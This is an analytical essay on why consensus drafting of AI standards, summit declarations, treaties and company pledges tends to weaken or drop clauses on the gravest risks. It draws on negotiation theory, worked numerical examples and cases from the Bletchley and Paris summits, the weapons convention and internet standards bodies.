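# What consensus-based AI safety standards leave out, and why contentious items disappear

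## How consensus drafting works and how an item can disappear

Many of the rules and promises that now govern artificial intelligence are negotiated. Company engineers and national delegations write technical standards together, governments sign summit declarations and bargain over treaties, and AI developers publish joint safety pledges. The parties want different things, and each text must be acceptable to enough of them. Before the final version, drafters often cut back, move or delete clauses that one party dislikes.

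There are three common explanations for why items disappear from consensus drafts. One is that the text includes only what the least willing party will accept, when the others need that party's agreement (the lowest common denominator). Another is that powerful participants remove whatever would bind them. The third, offered by defenders of the practice, is that drafters rightly set aside questions nobody has settled yet. Which explanation is correct matters most for the gravest dangers. Consensus is a tolerable way to finish a text if the missing clauses are a random assortment, but if they are systematically the clauses about the worst outcomes, a signed agreement protects people less than it appears to.

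Consensus decision-making is much older than AI governance. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organizations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus.

### What counts as consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva bodies that publish technical standards, define consensus in their current rules of procedure as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but consensus does not require unanimity.

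Nearly every term there requires a judgement. The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists. The leadership decides, case by case, which interests count as "concerned" and whether an important enough part of them supports an objection. If the support is insufficient, the leadership records the objection and proceeds. If it is substantial, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection but need not succeed, and the objector may appeal. The rules are explicit that sustained opposition gives no right of veto.

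Diplomats use "consensus" more loosely. O'Hara argues in *Consensus in International Law* that it works there as a technique of authorization, suggesting widespread agreement without fixing the level. On that reading, a text can carry the authority of general agreement even though nobody has set a threshold for it.

### Five drafting arrangements

AI texts come out of five main arrangements, which differ in who holds the pen and what a refusal costs.

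*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes standards bodies as mostly led by industry and driven by consensus, with equal votes for each national delegation at ISO and IEC, whose joint subcommittee writes AI standards. Their standards are voluntary, though a legislature can make one binding by referring to it in law. A member first proposes a topic. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts. A working group writes a draft, and the committee normally comments on successive versions until the chair finds consensus. All the national bodies then vote, and they vote again if the draft changes on a technical point. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all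 votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. In a ballot of forty counted votes, all from participating members, it therefore takes eleven negative votes to defeat a draft.

Under ISO/IEC rules, a project also lapses automatically if it has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A committee stuck on a single clause can publish a Technical Specification, an intermediate document, while it waits for agreement, or it can drop the clause. The deadline gives even the clause's supporters a reason to drop it. The clause may then be missing for a while, since committees typically revise a standard only every five years, as Fort notes.

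Treaty conferences often use formal consensus, under which a text fails if any participating state objects. A state that dislikes a text must formally object to block it. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, defines an objection as a delegation's formal statement to the meeting, spoken or written, that it objects to adoption. States have disputed whether one objection is enough. The legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts the final UN conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, where Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text. Mexico suggested adopting it anyway because the UN had no established definition of consensus, and five other states spoke in support. Russia called this a manipulation of consensus. The president of the conference ruled that one state could block the text, and the conference did not adopt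 the treaty. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, however, Mexico's foreign minister, who was chairing, had declared consensus despite Bolivia's express objection.

The veto is therefore somewhat less absolute than the rule suggests, and a large state can probably rely on it more than a small one can. It also weakens when the majority can adopt the text in another forum. Days after the arms treaty failed to win consensus, the UN General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A state that threatens to block has less leverage if everyone knows that a vote will follow.

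The host government usually drafts a summit declaration, consults other governments, and then invites each one to sign or decline. A single refusal doesn't stop publication. But hosts want particular governments to sign, so those whose absence would embarrass the summit, and only those, can bargain almost as if they had a veto. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have largely worked this way.

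A public authority can appoint experts as independent chairs to write the text after consultation. Companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups comment on successive drafts (multistakeholder drafting), and the chairs decide what to keep without a vote on each clause. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was written this way. Objectors have only indirect power, but it can be considerable, because the companies meant to follow the text may refuse to sign it and the authority may refuse to approve it.

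A joint company pledge, such as the commitments AI developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024, binds only the companies that accept it. If the organizers want every leading developer to sign, any one of them can refuse over a single sentence. The organizers can keep that sentence only if they are willing to proceed without the company that objects.

### Six ways an item disappears

Suppose a first draft contains this invented sentence: "The parties commit to shut down any AI system that its operators can no longer control." If somebody objects, or seems likely to, a reader of the final text might find any of the following.

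| What happened | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing. The paragraphs on either side close up. |
| Weaker verb | "The parties note the importance of shutting down any AI system that its operators can no longer control." |
| Footnote or optional annex | In the main text, "The parties commit to manage AI systems responsibly." In an annex headed "for information", the original sentence. |
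| Renaming | "The parties commit to correct any AI system that shows unexpected behaviour." |
| Scope exclusion | The original sentence, word for word, and a new opening clause: "This agreement does not apply to AI systems for defence or research." |
| Never proposed | Nothing, and no earlier draft has the sentence either. Its supporters expected a refusal and kept it to themselves. |

Deletion is the easiest of these changes to catch, since anyone with both versions can see what is missing. Changing a verb can weaken a text just as much, but it looks like a minor edit. Under the UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted on 7 September 2001, both phrases are neutral and express "neither approval nor disapproval". In UN usage, a government that "notes" the importance of shutting a system down has therefore taken no position on it.

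The ISO/IEC (2021) drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, which a user must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation and "may" a permission. If drafters replace "shall" with "should" in a clause about shutdown, a company can leave out the shutdown mechanism and still truthfully claim conformity. A requirement also stops being binding if drafters move it to a footnote or an informative annex. A footnote to the main text cannot contain a requirement. An informative annex can contain optional requirements, but nobody has to meet them to conform.

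Renaming is harder to judge. The renamed sentence in the table covers more systems than the original, because plenty of software behaves unexpectedly while remaining under control. It also requires less, since a developer may "correct" a system without turning it off. Drafters may have honest reasons for renaming an item, such as when the old name meant different things to different delegations. The change should be judged by whether the new wording keeps the original duty, which a search for the missing phrase won't show.

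A scope exclusion leaves the wording intact, so supporters can keep quoting it. In the invented case, the promise still applies to a customer-service program but no longer to a military one. Exclusions are still ordinary drafting tools, and the ISO/IEC rules encourage committees to name subjects that a reader might wrongly assume a standard covers. The important questions are whether the danger lies in the excluded area and whether some other text addresses it.

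Some items never reach a draft because the rules discourage anyone from raising them. ISO and IEC tell drafters to choose only characteristics suitable for international acceptance, and to include only requirements that can be objectively verified. If no accepted test exists for whether operators still control a system, drafters have a reason to leave out the shutdown sentence before any delegation opposes it. Fort also points out that ISO and IEC respond to market need as expressed in their members' approved proposals, rather than choosing their own subjects. A member who finds less than two-thirds in favour may decide not to submit a proposal.

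### Which risks count as highest-stakes

A highest-stakes risk is one whose harm would be severe, large-scale or irreversible, whatever its probability. The main candidates are these:

- Loss of control: people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.
- Mass-casualty weapons: AI helps somebody to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Major cyberattack: attackers use AI to disable services that a whole country depends on, such as power or hospitals.
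- Autonomous weapons: machines select and attack people without a human decision.
- Mass violations of rights: a state or company uses AI to watch, sort or persecute whole populations.

The definition leaves out probability because probability is often what is in dispute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for international agreements on advanced general-purpose AI, reports that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is, and that some believe it could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". A definition that required an agreed probability would exclude that risk from the start, settling the argument in favor of those who think drafters should not address unsettled matters. The drawback is that the category includes both dangers with a long record and dangers with almost none.

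Scholefield and colleagues focus on misuse and malfunction, including cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Autonomous weapons and mass violations of rights fit the definition, although they do not require the most advanced general-purpose models. Leaving them out would also bias the result, because a text that kept its clause on biological weapons but lost its clause on mass surveillance would look like a complete success.

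### What drafting histories can and cannot show

An omission here means an item that appeared in an earlier version of a text, or that someone formally proposed, and that is missing or weaker in the final version. The best evidence of one is the text's drafting history, which consists of its successive versions and what is known about who asked for each change. Two dated versions show that a clause changed and roughly when. The record is sometimes more detailed. ISO/IEC rules, for example, require committees to respond to every comment, and the secretariat circulates the comments to members. Officials who settle a summit declaration by telephone may leave no comparable record.

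When the only early draft available is a leaked one, it may not be representative, because somebody chose to leak it. Castle and Pelc (2019), in *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations*, assembled 120 leaks from trade talks between 2006 and 2015. The leaks clustered around novel legal provisions and disproportionately served those who wanted to limit the commitments. In a case involving Canada and the EU, they also found that a negotiating text attracts more negative coverage when it leaks than when officials release it. If AI negotiations follow this pattern, leaked drafts will over-represent ambitious clauses that already had opponents, and the leaks may have helped to defeat those clauses. Counting what was later cut from such drafts would then overstate how often strong clauses are dropped. The pattern may not carry over, however, since AI safety campaigners have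 reason to leak a draft when they want to save a clause.

Showing that a draft changed is easier than showing why. The people most willing to talk to a reporter are often those who lost, and the winners may see no reason to explain themselves. A clause may be deleted simply because it repeated another clause or because nobody could say how to verify it. Drafters also sometimes put demands in a first draft that they expect to trade away, so a deletion may be a concession they planned from the start.

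Showing that omissions fall systematically on the highest-stakes clauses requires some idea of how often other clauses were dropped. Suppose a draft has ten clauses on the gravest risks and forty on everything else. If the final text drops four of the ten and sixteen of the forty, both groups have lost the same 40 percent. Accounts of a negotiation tend to dwell on the dramatic losses, so they may not cover the rest well enough to make this comparison.

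Successive drafts contain no record of items that nobody proposed, but proposals published outside the negotiations can partly fill this gap. Most of those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, with suggested limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. If no draft of a treaty ever contained such a limit, the published proposals would show that the idea was available to its drafters, but not whether anyone at the negotiations wanted it and kept quiet.

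## The view that consensus removes the gravest risks first

The political scientist Arild Underdal stated the lowest-common-denominator explanation formally in a 1980 study of fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic, and called it the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), trace it to three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, each state compares the consequences it expects from the options, and each state cares only about its own gains. Underdal concluded that if states also consider a measure "only on its own merits", their joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

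Underdal hedged this from the start, allowing that a reluctant state may give way to argument, payment or political pressure. In 1998 Underdal also narrowed the veto to pivotal states, those an agreement cannot do without. A large state is not necessarily pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect even though the United States had repudiated it.

The law would explain why consensus texts are weak in general. Explaining why they omit the gravest risks in particular also requires an argument about how much the parties disagree over those risks.

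### One reluctant party and a ceiling

Suppose five governments are negotiating how strict a safety test for AI developers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. No test exists yet, so the status quo is 0. The governments' ideal levels are 2, 5, 8, 9 and 9, and each will accept any level closer to its ideal than 0 is.

The government that wants 2 accepts levels up to 4, where it becomes indifferent because 4 and 0 are equally far from its ideal. The other four accept any level on the scale. Unanimity therefore permits at most 4, although those four want 5 or more. Majority voting would produce 8, the median, because the governments that want 8, 9 and 9 would vote down any lower level, and those that want 2, 5 and 8 would vote down any higher one.

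The reluctant government can cap the result but can't dictate it. It would like 2, everyone else would prefer something near 4, and all five would take either over nothing. Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of voting can determine the outcome. If the conference votes on 3.9 first, and on 2 only if 3.9 fails, the reluctant government vetoes 3.9 because it knows the others will then accept 2 rather than have no test. If the conference votes on 2 first, the others can veto it because they know the reluctant government prefers 3.9 to no test. A chair who decides which proposal is voted on last may therefore affect the result nearly as much as the reluctant government does.

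### Vetoes protect whatever already exists

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the general term "veto player" for a person or body, such as the holdout, whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The central claim of his *Veto Players* (2002) is that large changes become harder as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart. In the example, a sixth government that wanted 1 would cut the ceiling from 4 to 2, while one that wanted 6 would leave it at 4, since an extra veto cannot raise the ceiling.

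In this theory, unlike Underdal's, vetoes protect the status quo, which is not always the weak option. Hovi and Sprinz describe a 1996–97 conference on the European Union's treaties, where a group of governments led by the United Kingdom tried to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice but failed because they could not get unanimous support. Similarly, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, any permanent member could veto lifting them. Consensus favors the reluctant side in AI negotiations mainly because those negotiations tend to start with no rule in place. A government that got a shutdown clause into a treaty could later veto its removal.

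*The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), by the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, examines what happens after governments reach a first agreement. When they first negotiate, each can go its own way if they fail to agree. Once they have a common policy that they cannot easily leave, it continues until they agree to change it, even if it is outdated. Scharpf's main case was the European Community's agricultural policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above world market levels. Farmers overproduced, and the subsidies rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Changing the policy required the agreement of governments whose farmers benefited from it.

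If AI agreements follow the same path, a weak first text becomes the fallback in every later negotiation. Scharpf also warned that members may give up the power to act alone without gaining the ability to act together. That danger is probably small for a summit declaration, since its signatories can still pass any laws they like. It is larger for rules that govern a common market, where members often cannot add their own.

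### Broad membership and deep commitments

If each additional party may accept less than the others, an agreement that everybody joins should require little of anyone. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth and depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who took high rates of compliance as a sign that treaties work well. Downs and colleagues compared this to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes after the school has cut its rehearsals, when the orchestra may make few mistakes only because it has switched to easier music.

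Downs and colleagues give a diplomatic example, the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution program. Its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and provided no means of enforcing the minimal limits that remained, and pollution increased. Downs and colleagues also modelled a tariff treaty between two states that would otherwise charge each other 100 percent. A 5 percent cut holds if each side can threaten two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much deeper than 37 percent. On this reasoning, an agreement without penalties will be shallow whoever joins it, because states have too much to gain by breaking a deep one.

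Downs and colleagues wrote that they "do not know" whether states must choose between breadth and depth. Later research has not settled the question. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) tested for this tradeoff in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Both have made decisions by consensus, although the GATT's founding agreement allowed majority votes. Using a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries, they found that each institution increased trade among its members most when it had the fewest members. The effect shrank as membership grew and eventually became statistically insignificant.

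Bearce and colleagues blame two uses of the veto. Members could not agree to ban the new forms of protection that replaced tariffs, and under the GATT a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The explanation is plausible, though much else changed in world trade over those decades. Bearce and colleagues also concede that the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization were an exception, producing a more demanding agreement with far more members after the United States and the European Community used their power to force a conclusion.

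Studies that compare different agreements at the moment of signing have found little sign of a trade-off between breadth and depth, as Bearce and colleagues acknowledge. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the idea "too simple and probably misleading", because an agreement can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off is real for a group's initial trade agreement, when the members of large groups want very different things, but not for later ones. If that carries over to AI, where most agreements are first attempts, broad participation may be making agreements shallower now in a way it would not later, but the evidence is too mixed to assume so.

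### Why grave risks might fare worst

None of this singles out the gravest risks, but a simple calculation can. Suppose three governments must each decide whether to accept a measure that would remove a risk entirely. Each government multiplies its own estimate of the risk's probability (p) by the loss it would suffer (L), subtracts the cost of the measure (c), and refuses if the result is negative. The measure passes only if all three accept. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

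| | Grave risk (L = 1,000, c = 10) | Milder risk (L = 50, c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried government | p = 0.05, net benefit 40 | p = 0.5, net benefit 15 |
| Moderate government | p = 0.02, net benefit 10 | p = 0.45, net benefit 12.5 |
| Skeptical government | p = 0.005, net benefit −5 | p = 0.4, net benefit 10 |
| Average net benefit | 15 | 12.5 |
| Result under consensus | Fails | Passes |

The measure against the grave risk is worth more on average, but it fails because the governments' estimates of that risk are so far apart. The worried government's estimate is ten times the skeptical government's, while for the milder risk it is only a quarter higher. Severity by itself helps a measure pass, because a government accepts whenever its estimate is at least c/L, and a larger loss lowers that threshold. The threshold is 1 in 100 for the grave risk and 1 in 5 for the milder one. If the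 grave loss were 2,000, the skeptical government's estimate would just meet the threshold, and it would agree.

The same numbers also determine what a consensus text could contain. The skeptic expects to lose 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 from the grave risk, so it will accept a measure that costs up to 5. For the milder risk, it will accept a cost of up to 20. The average expected loss is slightly larger for the grave risk (25 against 22.5), yet consensus permits only a quarter as much spending on it as on the milder risk. A sentence that only names the risk requires no spending, so every party can accept it, whatever its estimate of the risk. The view therefore predicts that the final text will still mention the gravest risks but will leave out costly commitments to address them. Drafting histories can be used to test this prediction.

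Experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control of an AI system, as Scholefield and colleagues reported, and scientific caution about extreme outcomes may widen the gap between governments' estimates. But some grave risks are less contested. If all three governments put the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack at 0.02, each would gain 10 from the measure and it would pass. On this reasoning, consensus should be most likely to remove measures against dangers that are both severe and disputed. A text that kept its clause on weapons but lost its clause on loss of control would fit this prediction rather well.

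The calculation also unrealistically assumes that every government faces the same cost. A limit on the most advanced models costs a country with leading AI developers much more than it costs a country with none. If the moderate government faced a cost of 30, it would refuse too, even though it was just as worried. An outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the government doubts the risk or objects to the cost, and the government may prefer to cite doubt.

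The example also doesn't prove that the refusal is a mistake, because taking the average gives all three estimates equal weight. If the skeptic is right, the measure would cost each government 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5, and the veto would save everyone money. Besides showing that a party vetoed action on a severe risk, critics of consensus therefore need a reason to think that the least worried party is not usually the best informed.

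### The complaint about AI texts

AI safety researchers and campaigners have made the practical version of this argument about particular texts. The statement from the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit drew some of the sharpest criticism, for containing almost nothing on catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, calling that failure "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". It also reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

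Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, had seen the draft before the summit began. In Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), the article that made the draft public, Miotti called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and a wasted chance to build on the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, complained in the same article that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing.

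Consensus may not have produced the bad result these critics described. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and Transformer attributed the draft's omission of them to that attitude among the summit's leadership. A host that doesn't believe in a risk may leave it out before anybody else can object. The United Kingdom then declined to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. Under Underdal's law, the parties that refuse to sign should be those that find the text too demanding, but the British government said it wanted more.

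The law fits the complaint about autonomous weapons much better. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by formal consensus, which gives every state a veto. In November 2026, governments meeting under it in Geneva gave up on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules that most of them had backed, after a state used its veto. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that "the consensus principle of the CCW has led to an empty agreement". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, quotes the remark and reaches much the same verdict.

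Each of these complaints concerns a single text, and none of the critics compares what happened to the clauses on extreme risks with what happened to the other clauses. The complaints are therefore better evidence that serious clauses are removed than that they are removed first.

### How agreements rise above the minimum

Underdal's law assumes that everyone must agree and that each measure stands alone. Negotiators can often change one or the other.

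Members can change the voting rule. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 percent of formal decision rules but 79 percent of those used in practice. Governments evidently prefer consensus even where they could vote, which suggests that a right to vote helps little unless members are ready to use it. When they are, voting can make a large difference. European talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars in the late 1980s under unanimity, and an ambitious agreement became possible once the Community moved to majority voting.

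A package deal joins several measures in one decision. If the three governments in the table had to accept or reject both measures together, the skeptic would lose 5 from the measure against the grave risk and gain 10 from the measure against the milder one, so all three would agree. The skeptic would still prefer the milder measure alone, so the package holds only if the others can credibly refuse to pass that measure separately. Scharpf describes a bargain of this kind, in which Germany accepted the common agricultural policy in exchange for a common market for its industrial exports. The bargain avoided a veto, but the Community then found the farm policy very hard to reform.

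Side payments work more directly. The worried government expects to gain 40 from the measure against the grave risk, so it could pay the skeptic 6 and still come out far ahead. This counts against the pessimists, because the same disagreement that defeats the measure also means a small payment can win the skeptic's consent. Payments can also go to parties other than the holdout. In the 1980s the United Kingdom was the least ambitious party in European talks on pollution from large power plants. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other members compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then conceded, although the unanimity rule allowed it to block the agreement.

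Buying consent creates its own problems. Scharpf describes how the West German federal government repeatedly bought the states' support, and how its share of total tax revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983. A party that expects a payment also has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. In AI negotiations, the holdout may be one of the world's richest countries, or a company worth more than most countries could offer it. Concessions on trade or security might still persuade a rich country, but they are hard to arrange at a two-day summit on AI.

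Scharpf thought that governments could sometimes stop bargaining and treat a matter as a shared problem. He thought they were more likely to do this if they felt vulnerable together, as some small European states did. This is a reason to doubt that grave risks fare worst, since a danger that threatens everyone equally ought to be the best candidate for a common effort. But this applies only if every government perceives the danger, and the skeptical government in the example does not.

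Negotiators can also let the reluctant party out, wholly or in part. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, calls Underdal's law "properly pessimistic" and recommends agreements among fewer, carefully chosen countries. If the government that wanted 2 left the five-party talks on the safety test, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 10. That is a good trade only if the missing government has few of the AI developers. A formal opt-out has the same weakness. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, discuss a compromise in which states with different compliance costs get separate bilateral terms. Tailored terms waste less than a single offer to everybody, but negotiators have to work out each set separately.

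The most thorough reply is to give members different duties under one agreement. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on assuming that all members adopt the same policy. In one of its numerical examples, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty that includes all five and sets different limits cuts the total from 6 to about 2.2. If the heavy polluter stays outside, the total is about 3.5, and the four members together pollute more than they would under the broader treaty. The others value the heavy polluter's cut, although it is modest, enough to make deeper cuts in return.

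Gilligan's model makes this easier than it would be in practice. In the model, the treaty fails if any invited state refuses, so the heavy polluter cannot stay out and benefit from everyone else's cuts, as it would prefer. The result also depends on members being able to detect and punish cheating. Even so, it undermines any general claim that including reluctant states makes an agreement weak.

In much of AI safety policy, governments could probably set different reporting requirements, testing budgets or deadlines for countries and companies in different positions. A red line leaves far less room for such differences. If an agreement forbids building AI systems that nobody can shut down but lets one leading developer build them, the others have accepted a restriction without removing the danger.

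## The view that powerful participants remove what would bind them

Under Underdal's law, any party whose consent is necessary, rich or poor, can limit what a text requires. A rival explanation is that the parties with the most influence over the draft remove the clauses that would constrain them, largely regardless of how severe the risk is. A large AI developer has much the same reason to oppose compulsory audits of hiring software as to oppose a ban on releasing dangerous models, since it would have to pay for the audits and would lose sales under the ban.

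### Deciding what gets discussed

Opponents of a clause don't need to remove it if nobody proposes it. Political scientists made this point in a dispute about city government. In a 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He judged people influential if they successfully initiated proposals, and found that different people prevailed in each area. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method misses the issues that powerful people keep from coming up. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this practice "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

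The simplest way to keep out an unwelcome clause during drafting is to control the agenda. Whoever writes the first draft, or defines the committee's task, can put the clause out of scope before anyone proposes it. If the task is "good management of AI projects", the chair can turn away a proposed ban on certain systems without discussing its merits.

According to Bachrach and Baratz, one party has power over another only if they disagree, the second gives way, and it does so because it fears losing something it values more than the point in dispute. If a soldier halts at a sentry's order because he believes soldiers should obey sentries, the sentry's gun is irrelevant and the sentry has exercised no power. Similarly, a delegate who drops a shutdown clause because an engineer has shown that nobody can test for it has been persuaded, whereas one who drops it for fear that the largest developers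 will walk out has yielded to power.

They also discuss the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only bills it will like may see every bill become law without having any power over Congress. Similarly, if companies sign everything the chair of an AI code writes, the chair may simply have learned what they will sign.

Non-decisions are hard to use as evidence because they leave little trace. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept had never become a useful analytic tool, partly because it fails to separate covert control from bias built into the system. The distinction matters for AI committees. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver for *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) that money does not necessarily change an academic's views, but that there is "self-selection" because critics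 of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. A committee that recruits from those posts will hear fewer objections even if no company tells anyone what to say.

### How strong states steer a consensus

Trade negotiations show how unequal power can affect outcomes even when every state formally has a veto. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of bargaining in the GATT and the World Trade Organization. In law-based bargaining, states rely on their rights under the rules, so no state ends up worse off and the gains are roughly even. In power-based bargaining, states also use leverage from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" the process. The outcome is lopsided and may leave some states worse off, although all have formally agreed to it.

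Steinberg found that states launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining, when they set the binding obligations. The European Community and the United States dominated agenda-setting. They still had a reason to keep the consensus rule, because the process gave them information they used to write the agenda. Steinberg calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because it lets states honor the principle of sovereign equality while the strong states decide the result.

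A report from Geneva by Raghavan (1991), *U.S., EC AND GATT VERSUS SOUTH?*, describes what this looked like near the end of one round. The head of the GATT had told the chairs of seven negotiating groups to produce clean texts by the end of the month. Observers expected the United States, the European Community and the GATT secretariat to push through terms that the two large powers had already privately agreed in outline. Raghavan did not name these observers, and the headline makes the report's slant fairly plain, but the sequence matches Steinberg's account.

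That round also produced a more demanding agreement with more members, as Bearce and colleagues acknowledged. Powerful participants may therefore want a strong text that mostly binds others, rather than a weak one. In the earlier example of five governments negotiating a safety test, the one that wanted level 2 capped the result at 4, whoever it was. On Steinberg's account, the result depends on which government it is. If it depends on the others for trade, they can make refusal so damaging that it accepts 8. If it is the largest market of the five, it may be able to threaten them and get 2.

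### Commercial stakes in internet standards

The best quantitative evidence on how commercial interests affect consensus drafting comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which a chair declares when well over half the active participants seem to agree. About half of IETF participants worked in the private sector in 1993, and more than 80 percent did by 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in a journal in 2012) tested whether this change had slowed agreement.

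Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He measured a group's commercial stakes by its "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net. Comparing commercial groups directly with academic ones would have been misleading, because the commercial groups might have faced harder technical problems. He therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which it publishes but does not endorse, as a control group. These documents go through the same process, often in the same groups, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

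In simplified form, the statistical model was

T = αS + βD + τ(D × S) + controls

where T is the number of days from first to final draft, S is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document, and D is the group's commercial share. The coefficient β captures any delay that goes with commercial participation in general, and τ captures the extra delay when the document is a standard. Simcoe estimated τ at 7.8 days per percentage point. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points, which implies nearly eight more months for a typical standard. Comparing documents within the same working group lowered the estimate to 5.4 days, and a method that allowed for drafts changing category raised it to 12.3.

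The delays were longest where companies were inventing new products and shortest where the technology was already settled. This supports the idea that participants fight hardest over text that affects their revenue, but it does not show that they delete such text. Many of the disputes were between companies, such as Microsoft and AOL, which submitted competing proposals on instant messaging. Simcoe adds that a longer fight may sometimes produce a better standard.

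Some drafts did become weaker before publication. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as merely informational, much as an ISO committee might move a requirement to an optional annex. IETF participants told Simcoe that standards occasionally became unendorsed documents but that the reverse did not happen. Another 933 drafts expired unpublished. Many of them were probably failed standards, though Simcoe did not trace who had stopped them. In a body with a deadline, delay alone can remove a clause, and a delay of eight months would take up more than a fifth of the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow.

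Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade, since they could not license patents to a rival or exchange support across several committees. A rights organization that joins an AI committee to defend one clause is likely to have the same problem. But the delay may also mean that academic and non-profit authors were less willing to compromise, in which case commercial participants were not the only ones causing delay.

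### The complaint from rights groups

Rights groups and trade unions also make a version of this argument, saying that attention to extreme future risks suits large AI developers and displaces harms that people already suffer. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals made this case in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that the signatories objected to a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted the summit to address algorithms that fire people or unfairly profile them for loans, as well as biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They added that dealing with such harms would lay the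 foundations for managing future ones.

The letter did not explain in detail why developers would prefer to discuss extreme risks. One plausible reason is that a rule about hypothetical future systems restricts nothing a company sells today, while a rule on hiring software or facial recognition would affect existing customers. This reason becomes weaker as models come closer to posing those extreme risks, because a limit would then block a product that is ready for sale.

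The alarming language at Bletchley came from the host government as well as the companies. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of causing 'catastrophic harm'*, reported that the government was seeking that wording. It may have had its own reasons. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the letter's organizers, pointed out that British public bodies were already using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. A summit about future systems let the government avoid discussing its own use of the technology.

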